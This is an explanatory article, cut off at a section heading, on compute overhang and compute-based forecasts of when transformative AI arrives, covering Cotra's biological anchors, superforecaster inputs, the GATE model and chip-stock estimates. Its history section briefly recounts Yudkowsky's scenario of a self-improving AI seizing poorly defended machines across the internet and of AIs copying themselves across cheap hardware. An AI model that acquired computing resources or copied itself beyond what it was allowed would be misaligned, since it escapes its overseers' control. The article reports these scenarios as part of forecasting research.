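# Compute overhang and whether transformative AI arrives before hardware and data limits

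## What is a compute overhang, and what does it mean for AI to arrive before it is used up?

A compute overhang is computing power that exists, or that someone could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses to build or run the most capable AI. Some writers call it a hardware overhang or a computing overhang. Forecasters care about it because much recent AI progress has come from multiplying the computing power behind each new model, which developers could do so quickly partly because the chips and training text already existed. Those stocks run down with use, so a forecast of when AI will match skilled humans across most cognitive work (AGI), or change the world as much as the industrial revolution did (transformative AI), depends on whether it does so before they run out.

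The World Wide Web spread in a similar way. Steve Newman recalls in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that it went from obscure technical standard to household name very quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems bought for AOL or corporate e-mail.

### Compute and what it buys

AI researchers use "compute" to mean computing work or capacity. They count the work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. They often express capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

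Training compute is the computation used to make a model. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that it predicts text better. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s would take 14 days to do this at their rated speed, but a month or more in practice, because real clusters run well below that speed.

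Inference compute is the work of running the finished model, at about two FLOP per parameter per token. For the same model, that is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the thousand chips switch from training to inference, they can in theory produce 5 million tokens a second, enough to run half a million copies at once at ten tokens a second each. Memory limits reduce that number in practice, but whoever owns enough hardware to train a model still owns enough to run a very large number of copies. Much of the early writing on overhangs relies on this point.

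Chips can be busy and still count as "unused" for training, because a lab could move them from other work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a frontier lab that divides its chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. At full speed, the lab puts half its compute into research on stronger models and 5 percent into safety research. It could also move the chips that answer customers' questions to training.

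A scaling law is an empirical formula for what extra training compute buys. It usually has the form

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L is the model's average error in predicting text, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable error by about 11 percent, and halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times. That sounds hopeless until one looks at how fast compute has grown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a doubling of training compute about every six months since the early 2010s, and at that pace twenty doublings take ten years. A scaling law gives steady progress only while somebody keeps multiplying the input. It also predicts error on text, and leaves open which tasks a model with a given error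 can do. The case that made many people take scaling seriously was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it was the largest neural network anyone had trained by more than a factor of ten, and the benefits of size kept coming where many had expected them to fade.

Better algorithms can substitute for some additional chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer uses four times as much compute as last year, and new methods get the same result from a third of the compute, effective compute has grown twelvefold. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported in 2010 that computers had become about 43 million times faster at a benchmark production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000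 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

The two terms being multiplied are linked. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster hardware also lets researchers run more, and more varied, experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. If hardware growth slows, algorithmic progress may slow too.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase dates back to at least 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of self-improving AI, used it in *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the essay to late that year. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself slowly on a thousand processors, then takes over poorly defended machines across the internet or rents more cloud computing. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve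 only ten times faster, but thought that could still be enough to start a runaway process. He also noted a subtler overhang in data, since humans don't efficiently use the experimental results they have already gathered.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied the idea to the question of when AI will arrive. They began with several AI researchers' claim that computers will deliver cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within a few decades, and that the software will follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will arrive before 2060. The step from hardware to software is the weak one. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's account of their talk, says that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 and twenty times as many people in computer science had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent.

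They then considered what each view of that step implies. If software comes easily once the hardware is there, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of what its makers can afford. They will have little spare hardware for extra copies, and whatever happens next can go only as fast as people build more chips. If software is hard, hardware will keep getting cheaper for years after it has passed the human level. When someone finds the missing insight, they can run many copies of the AI at once, or run faster or larger versions. People who think the software is easy should therefore expect an early and gradual transition, while those who think it is hard should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg found it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

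Others repeated the pessimist's argument. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn as saying that each year without the algorithm adds to the overhang, because Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continues. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom described AIs that copy themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people. In the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (also 2014), as summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom treats the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. "Content" the machine has not yet read, such as the text of the internet,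 also lowers recalcitrance.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gave what became a standard definition of the term. An overhang is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once there is one such system, there are probably a great many. AI Impacts contrasts this with a situation in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI starts out rare. The definition concerns the cost of running a system, not the cost of training it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also focuses on running systems, but raises a different worry, that cheap hardware increases the number of organisations that could afford a superintelligence. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could.

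This kind of overhang requires researchers to have left useful hardware unused, and critics doubted they would. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any promising system would already be running on close to the most powerful hardware plausibly available, so Bostrom's idea assumes that AI researchers pass up an obvious gain. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made a similar objection about text, saying that an AI able to read the internet very fast would surely have read most of it while becoming that clever.

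The critics were right about text, since GPT-3 was trained on internet text in 2020 and was well short of human level. The record on hardware is more mixed. GPT-3 cost little by the standards of industrial spending, yet nobody had trained a model even a tenth of its size before, so for a while companies could have paid for larger models than they trained. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from the months after GPT-3's release, predicted that it would prompt Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, nobody had announced one. Companies can leave hardware unused because they don't believe using it would help.

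### Three meanings in current use

Once training very large models became the main route to better AI, the term drifted from running systems to training them, and it now covers at least three claims:

1. Enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.
2. Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger.
3. A few insights that researchers could plausibly find would make AGI cheap, well below the compute of the largest training runs so far.

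Critics call the claim that enough hardware already exists for transformative AI useless because it doesn't specify the methods. If the methods can be arbitrarily good, very little hardware would be enough, so the claim is close to trivially true and doesn't inform any decision, but it may be false for today's methods. A claim about whether there is enough hardware is informative only if it assumes a particular level of algorithmic knowledge. The world's total stock of chips is also the wrong quantity for most purposes, since what a lab does next depends on how much hardware it uses now and how much it could get.

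The reply is that the idea becomes useful again once one attaches a probability to finding those methods. The strategically important question is then how likely it is that the field is one or two easy insights away from AGI on a modest budget. This is claim 3, so the reply replaces the bare statement that sufficient hardware exists with what people probably meant by it. Claim 3 is fuzzier, because even someone who knew every possible design for an AGI would be unsure how long researchers would take to think of the cheap ones. Claim 2 is the easiest to measure, and some writers would make it the official definition for that reason, though it has little to do with the sudden takeoff that Bostrom had in mind.

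Part of the confusion comes from a disagreement about when takeoff begins. Bostrom dates it from human-level AI, while later writers, including Paul Christiano, also count the acceleration that weaker systems cause before then. It helps to split the overhang at human-level AI too.

A pre-AGI overhang exists to the extent that developers could find a method sufficient for AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest size they could reach at short notice. This might already be the case. Current methods with obvious adjustments might be enough, given a scaling effort smaller than a Manhattan Project. If they are not, insights within reach might make such an effort sufficient.

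The post-AGI overhang is the gap in capability between the first AGI and a system trained with the same amount of compute but with the better methods that AI-assisted research soon finds. The first AGI will probably use inefficient methods, so this gap can be wide even when every chip in the world is busy. "Algorithmic overhang" is a clearer name for it, which leaves "compute overhang" for the hardware.

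### Reserves and flows

Idle chips and unused text are reserves that a developer can draw on only once, while cheaper chips and new methods keep arriving year after year. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* used this difference to argue against Bostrom. The commenter said that overhangs in hardware and content are one-off events, while continuing growth in hardware helps every software project and gives no special reason to expect an explosion in AI.

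Fast growth in AI has come from both at once, and simple arithmetic shows what happens when the reserve gives out. Suppose the largest training run quadruples every year, which is what a doubling every six months amounts to. Suppose that the supply of chips only doubles every year, and that the supply today could support a run 64 times larger than the largest so far. (These last two figures are for illustration.) The gap halves each year and closes after six. In general it lasts

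t = ln R / (ln g − ln s)

years, where R is the size of the gap, g the yearly growth factor of the largest run and s that of the supply.

In this example, a reserve twice as large lasts only one year longer, so a forecaster can badly misjudge the stock of chips and still get the date the reserve runs out roughly right. Errors in the two growth rates shift that date more. When the gap closes, growth slows from fourfold a year to twofold, the growth rate of the flow.

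Other inputs are harder to sort. Text has a flow as well as a stock, because people write more every year. Published algorithmic improvements that developers have not yet applied belong to the reserve. Future inventions belong to the flow, which depends partly on compute for experiments.

### The two dates

AI arrives before the overhang runs out if the arrival date, when AI reaches some stated capability, comes before the slowdown date, when the inputs can no longer grow much faster than their underlying flows.

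The same made-up numbers show why it matters whether AGI arrives before or after the slowdown. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If AGI needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training run, it arrives in just under three years. The slowdown is then still three years away, and developers could immediately start a run nine times larger. If AGI instead needs a trillion times the effective compute of today's largest run, it would take eleven years at the fast rate, but fast growth ends after six. Arrival slips to about thirteen years from now if methods keep improving at the old rate, though they may well slow down too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of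 capability. On that assumption, AGI would arrive in about sixteen years. The model's assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made improvements to software lead to further improvements without new hardware.

If transformative AI arrived before the overhang was used up, training runs would still be growing quickly when it appeared, so people would see no slowdown beforehand. Developers would also still have room to scale it up. *Are we in an AI overhang?* describes an extreme case, in which a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 can design better algorithms and hardware.

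If the slowdown comes first, budgets stop multiplying and each new generation of models takes longer or improves less. If the thousandfold model poses no obvious challenge to human supremacy, the same post expects progress to fall back to the Moore's-law rates of the 2010s. In the slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, simple scaling of data and model size sputters out, but progress doesn't stop completely. Predicted arrival dates then spread over a much longer period, because when growth is slow, a small disagreement about how much progress is still needed becomes a difference of years.

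The overhang can run out gradually, since chips, text and easy algorithmic gains can run short in different years. AI's arrival is also spread over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose milestones *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adopts, puts a year and a half at full speed between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A slowdown could fall between the two, and its effect would depend on how much headroom was left. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) works through a case in which superintelligence needs a hundred times the compute of AGI while effective physical compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. Hardware adds no delay if the hundredfold headroom already exists, but if there is none, that growth takes about 18 years to supply the difference.

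By Shulman and Sandberg's argument, a late arrival leaves the largest overhang, but in the arithmetic above it leaves the smallest. The difference depends on what developers do with new chips before AI arrives. In 2010, AI researchers had little use for most of the hardware that Moore's law produced, so it piled up. Developers who know how to turn chips into capability use them as they become available. A lab that pauses partly returns to the earlier situation, since installed compute keeps growing and, as *Agreements Have a Clock* notes, the lab then reaches each later level of capability with more of it. Even if nobody pauses and training takes every available chip, the overhang that AI Impacts defined remains, because when the last training run ends, its chips can run copies of the trained model.

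## How have forecasters used computing power to date the arrival of AI?

Forecasters who date AI from computing power compare the compute that training a transformative AI would need with the compute that a developer could afford for a single training run in each future year. Nobody knows how much is needed, so they spread probability over many possible amounts, then ask how likely it is that affordable compute has overtaken the requirement by a given date. In symbols,

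A(y) = S(y) × H(y) × E(y)

P(affordable by year y) = P(N ≤ A(y))

where N is the requirement in FLOP using the algorithms of some reference year, S is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one run, H is the FLOP a dollar buys, and E is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference year. A is therefore effective compute.

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to require 10^26, 10^28, 10^30, 10^32 or 10^34 FLOP. A developer can afford 10^25 today, and that amount grows tenfold every two years. It reaches 10^26 after two years, so the probability that the developer can afford enough is then 20 percent. That probability rises to 40 percent after six years and 60 percent after ten. If growth slows after year eight to tenfold every eight years, the probability reaches 60 percent in year sixteen instead of year ten, and 100 percent in year forty-eight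 instead of year eighteen. The dates for 20 and 40 percent don't change.

### From Good to Carlsmith

Attempts to date AI this way are much older than modern machine learning. In 1970 the British statistician I. J. Good projected that machines at least as intelligent as people would arrive in about 1993. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed more of his arithmetic in *Mind Children* (1988), estimating that a humanlike computer needs 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend in hardware held, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Readers still argue over whether he was predicting AI or only the hardware for it, though he did expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. One H100 now runs at about a hundred times the speed he estimated, but his estimate was for running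 a mind, and training one takes far more operations.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most careful estimate of the computing power needed to run a system that matches the brain. One of his methods counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second and the arithmetic needed to imitate each one. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He found 10^13 to 10^17 the most plausible range, which spans a factor of 10,000, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

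### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a full forecast from estimates of the brain's computing power. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose running copies would amount to transformative AI. She used six analogies with biology, which she called anchors, to build a probability distribution over the computing power that training would require. The medians and weights below come from a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

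| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with very slow feedback | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
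| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest: at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra set her median much higher because engineered devices are usually much less efficient than natural ones, and because a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system DeepMind had already trained, used enough compute to be transformative. For the evolution anchor, she treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

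The neural network anchors carry 65 percent of the weight and take more steps to calculate. Cotra starts with a network that does about as much computation as the brain for each "subjective second", the time a person would take to process the same data. She derives its number of parameters from the usual ratio of parameters to computation in neural networks, and the number of training examples it needs from scaling laws. The length of each example, which she calls the effective horizon length, is roughly how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For answering a question about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence, while for running a company it could be years. Multiplying the number of examples by their length and by the computation per subjective second gives the training compute. Cotra considered the horizon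 length her largest source of uncertainty, and her values for it range over a factor of a billion.

Adding the weights from the top of the table gives 30 percent after the genome anchor and 60 percent after the medium-horizon anchor. If each anchor were a single number instead of a distribution, the cumulative probability would pass one half at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is about ten billion times the compute Google used to train PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022.

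Cotra then forecast what a developer could afford:

- **Hardware price.** The cost of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) gives her breakdown of a 144-fold fall over about twenty years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 2 each from spreading research costs over longer periods, spreading sale prices the same way, and economies of scale. Several of these gains come from chip designs changing more slowly, so chips could keep getting cheaper after they stop getting much better.
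- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it approaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, her comparisons, took about half a percent for four years.
- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three and a half years, and the total saving is capped at somewhere between tenfold and 100,000-fold depending on the anchor. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every sixteen months, but she assumed slower progress on transformative AI because nobody can optimise directly for a task that no machine yet performs.

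The model gave about an 8 percent chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's own forecast was similar, at 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2050. In her introduction to the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were still poorly estimated and asked readers not to circulate the headline graphs. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers may by then have found other routes to transformative AI.

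Cotra's forecast already assumes that spending on training runs can grow rapidly only for a limited time. AlphaStar's final training run, the most expensive in a published paper at the time, had cost about $1 million, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 required roughly fourfold growth a year. She expected that pace to end around 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of US GDP in the early 2040s, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy. In her model, most of the probability of transformative AI arriving therefore falls well after the rapid growth in spending ends.

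### How the inputs have held up

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She did so mainly because she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate other sciences. A model might also learn to do that work from short-horizon training. She had also been too pessimistic about some hardware inputs. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large buyers paid a half to a third of the prices she had used, and training runs used about half of the chips' rated speed instead of a third. Together, these changes meant that a dollar bought 6 to 14 times as much compute. However, she had become less confident that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025.

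In Cotra's revised forecast, the probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra expected this slowdown because the spending boom could not last if it failed to produce transformative AI. Such an abrupt change is hard to defend because it requires confidence that spending growth will slow close to 2040. Uncertainty about that date should make the change more gradual.

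The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held the same year, included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. Of these, 31 or 32 answered each relevant question. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
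|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (2022 figure) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves to about 2090. Their slower growth in spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input. Yet by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than they expected by the end of 2024. Compute was also already cheaper than either they or Cotra had predicted. Cotra was closer, even though the superforecasters made their forecasts later and for an earlier date. Some of the gap on price arose because the question asked about retail prices, while large companies get discounts. The algorithm question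 covered only image classification up to 2030.

The 2090 date came from running the model with the superforecasters' inputs, and wasn't their own prediction. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75 percent when asked directly, but they were answering a different question, because the survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year. They gave a 13 percent chance that AGI, which the survey defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070.

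The larger surprise was how fast algorithms improved. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares Cotra's forecast with Epoch AI's later measurements and finds that she was roughly right about spending and chip prices. Physical compute for the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, helped by longer training runs, which she had left out. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected about 1.3 times. Together, these gains increased effective compute 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute, but the rates she gave for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.3- to 2.6-fold.

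Alexander's corrected date of 2030 comes from a report card by John Crox (2025), who put Epoch AI's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson that also lets AI speed up AI research. It therefore doesn't show what date Cotra's own model would give with better inputs, but a rough calculation gives a similar one. By her figures, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. The halfway mark in the table of anchors, 3 × 10^34, is about eight million times higher. Reaching it would take 17 to 19 years at 2.3- to 2.6-fold growth a year, but under seven at 10.7-fold growth, which gives a date around 2032. (This treats each anchor as a single number and ignores algorithmic gains before 2025.) The faster route needs another 5,000-fold increase in physical compute on top of the better algorithms, so the early date depends on growth not slowing when Cotra thought it would.

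The anchors are harder to judge. Alexander argues that they barely matter, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date by itself, which fits the table. He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and haven't transformed the world. But this confuses the length of task a finished model can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long training must wait for feedback. A model trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. The short-horizon anchor also remains untested, because developers haven't yet used close to 10^32 FLOP on a training run.

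In an early critique, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra used fixed values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, when she should have given each a range. Ranges would have made both very early and very late dates more likely in her model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. It calls for independent teams to test the models' assumptions and compare the models' predictions with events.

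### Letting the economy choose the spending

Cotra had to assume how much money developers would spend, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates spending within a model of the world economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which together determine the stock of effective compute. Training compute and inference compute then determine how many of the economy's tasks AI can do, and how much of each task it can do. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner, who by default foresees all of this, chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

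Unlike Cotra's equations, GATE accounts for the extra cost of building chips and factories too quickly and for the energy limits that hold back expansion. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE for separating hardware improvements, which help only newly installed chips, from software improvements, which help every chip already in use. But GATE doesn't model shortages of training data, and it reduces algorithmic progress to a single number.

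Under the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so it would be worth investing an enormous amount to get a machine that could do all their work a few years sooner. If the result were right, society could sensibly buy far more hardware than it was buying. The $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project would be a fiftieth of the optimal investment for one year.

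In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on GATE, don't accept its default results as they stand. They call its prediction of 23 percent economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also examine why real investors spend so much less than the model predicts. One possible reason is that AI companies capture only part of the value they create, but allowing for this barely changes the model's predicted investment for 2025. Adding an even chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks lowers it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that robots will become cheap. Or the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

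Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This evidence is weak because the investment figure assumes a planner who knows how much compute full automation requires, and Cotra's anchors differ on that by a factor of 10^13. An investor facing the same uncertainty would have good reason to wait and see whether the next tenfold increase in compute pays off. GATE is more useful for showing how much spending could still rise if each round of investment succeeds, which Cotra's fixed growth rates can't represent.

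### What if software comes last?

In Cotra's model, Davidson's model and GATE, hardware is the last requirement for AI to arrive. Algorithms improve fairly smoothly, and once developers have enough effective compute, they know roughly how to use it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says that AGI comes from improving and scaling current methods, with no new algorithmic paradigm. Moravec also used hardware to set the date, but he allowed for more delay after the hardware arrived.

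Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the brain's computing power is only a measure of what the brain's own algorithm uses. A machine running a different algorithm might need vastly more or vastly less, and the amount changes whenever somebody finds a better method. A bad method might fail on any plausible amount of hardware, while the right one could work on a single computer. Alexander compares this to flight. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and people could by 1920, but a smooth trend in engine efficiency would be a poor guide to when that changed. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky thought AI should arrive earlier than Cotra forecast, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better paradigm first. He also mocked such forecasts for tending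 to put AI about thirty years away. Cotra's date in 2020 was exactly thirty years away, and Good's in 1970 was twenty-three.

Defenders of compute-based forecasts reply that hardware has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers, and that much software progress consists of learning to use new hardware. The evidence from computer chess is mixed. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that win by far more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware mattered much more. But no realistic amount of hardware would make the 1995 program play at a 2015 level, which suggests that software matters more for reaching a new level of play. Transformative AI is like the second case, because no program has yet achieved it.

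Another defence of the framework is that it can represent Yudkowsky's view. A reader's review under *Draft report on AI timelines* explains how someone who thinks data is the bottleneck could use it: move most of the probability to very high compute requirements, then replace the rate of algorithmic progress with a forecast of how quickly data improves. A forecaster could treat missing paradigms the same way. This flexibility makes the framework hard to refute, but if current methods lack something essential, the date depends on when researchers find it, which the compute arithmetic does little to predict.

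Events since 2021 have mostly supported Cotra's method, but also Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive sooner than she estimated. Progress has come from scaling recognisable descendants of the 2020 methods, and Astral Codex Ten finds only one clear break in the trend, when models learned around 2024 to use more compute while answering. Because existing methods improved quickly, dates well before 2050 now look more likely than they did to Cotra, even without a new paradigm. However, until transformative AI exists, steady progress can't show how much compute it requires. If Yudkowsky is right that something is still missing, hardware will keep accumulating in the meantime, and Shulman and Sandberg expected a late and abrupt transition in that case.

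Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, object from the other side. They argue that forecasts put too much weight on one or two ingredients when everything has to arrive together. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, already deployed at scale. They then estimate the chance of each of ten steps by 2043, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded:

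| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
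| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", since the steps would need to average about 79 percent each for the product to reach 10 percent. They argue that the steps are generic enough to cover every realistic route, and that the probabilities properly account for success at earlier steps. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would face higher risks of war and regulation.

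The method is sound if those answers hold, but the second is doubtful in places. An AGI that costs under $25 an hour to run must already use its hardware efficiently, which should make it much easier to produce enough chips, so the 46 percent estimate for chips and power looks low once the cost step has succeeded. The definition also requires more than those in other forecasts. Cotra's 2022 definition of transformative AI doesn't require robots, because AI research can be automated entirely on computers.

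Without the steps for robots, running cost and expanding chip production, the combined probability would be 9 percent, so hardware and robots account for most of the pessimism. The lowest single estimate is 16 percent, for running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it on the brain performing 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. They allow for AGI needing up to 10,000 times more or less computation than the brain, and expect hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within fifteen years. The hardware probably arrives too late if their brain estimate is right, but a single H100 already matches the brain's speed under Carlsmith's estimate, which should make the running cost step far more likely than not to succeed.

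## How much unused hardware is left, and when must growth slow?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most of the hardware that AI runs on today had not been built, but chipmakers already had the means to make it. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Steve Newman lists the resources that were already available. Chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics processors (GPUs) a year, mainly for video games. Drawing a game's images and training a neural network both take huge numbers of simple calculations, so the chips needed little change. Factories could switch from other products to GPUs, and designers could quickly adapt the GPUs to language models. Plenty of text was already digital, and most office work had moved onto computers, where software could access it.

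Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which is probably too high. He also gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies growth of about 170-fold by the spring of 2026, when he was writing. The larger figure may come from sales records that start near zero. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data, for instance, start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so they omit chips sold earlier. Even 170-fold growth is more than the industry could have managed if it had needed to build the factories first, since a new one takes four or five years.

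### How many human-level systems could existing chips run?

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, those chips could run about 20 million human-level systems with the right software. Running around the clock, these systems would work as many hours as 84 million full-time employees. At the ends of his most plausible range, the chips could run 2 billion systems (at 10^13 FLOP per second) or 200,000 (at 10^17).

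This counts as an overhang under AI Impacts' definition throughout Carlsmith's range, since even his highest estimate would let the chips run 200,000 copies of the first human-level AI. The overhang nearly disappears under the much higher brain estimate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, which would let the same chips run only 20 to 200 systems. Better counts of chips can't settle the question because the brain estimates differ too much. Even at 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's computing capacity would take nearly ten years to grow by the ratio between Carlsmith's highest and lowest estimates.

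Running a model also takes more than arithmetic. A chip has to store the model's parameters, fetch them from memory repeatedly as the model writes, and keep a separate record of each task in progress. Large models are spread over many chips, which must exchange data at every step. Any of this can leave the arithmetic units idle, so the real number of systems would be lower. A November 2026 index listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest hardware is evidently better at running models than its rated speed implies.

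### How much of the hardware do the leading laboratories use?

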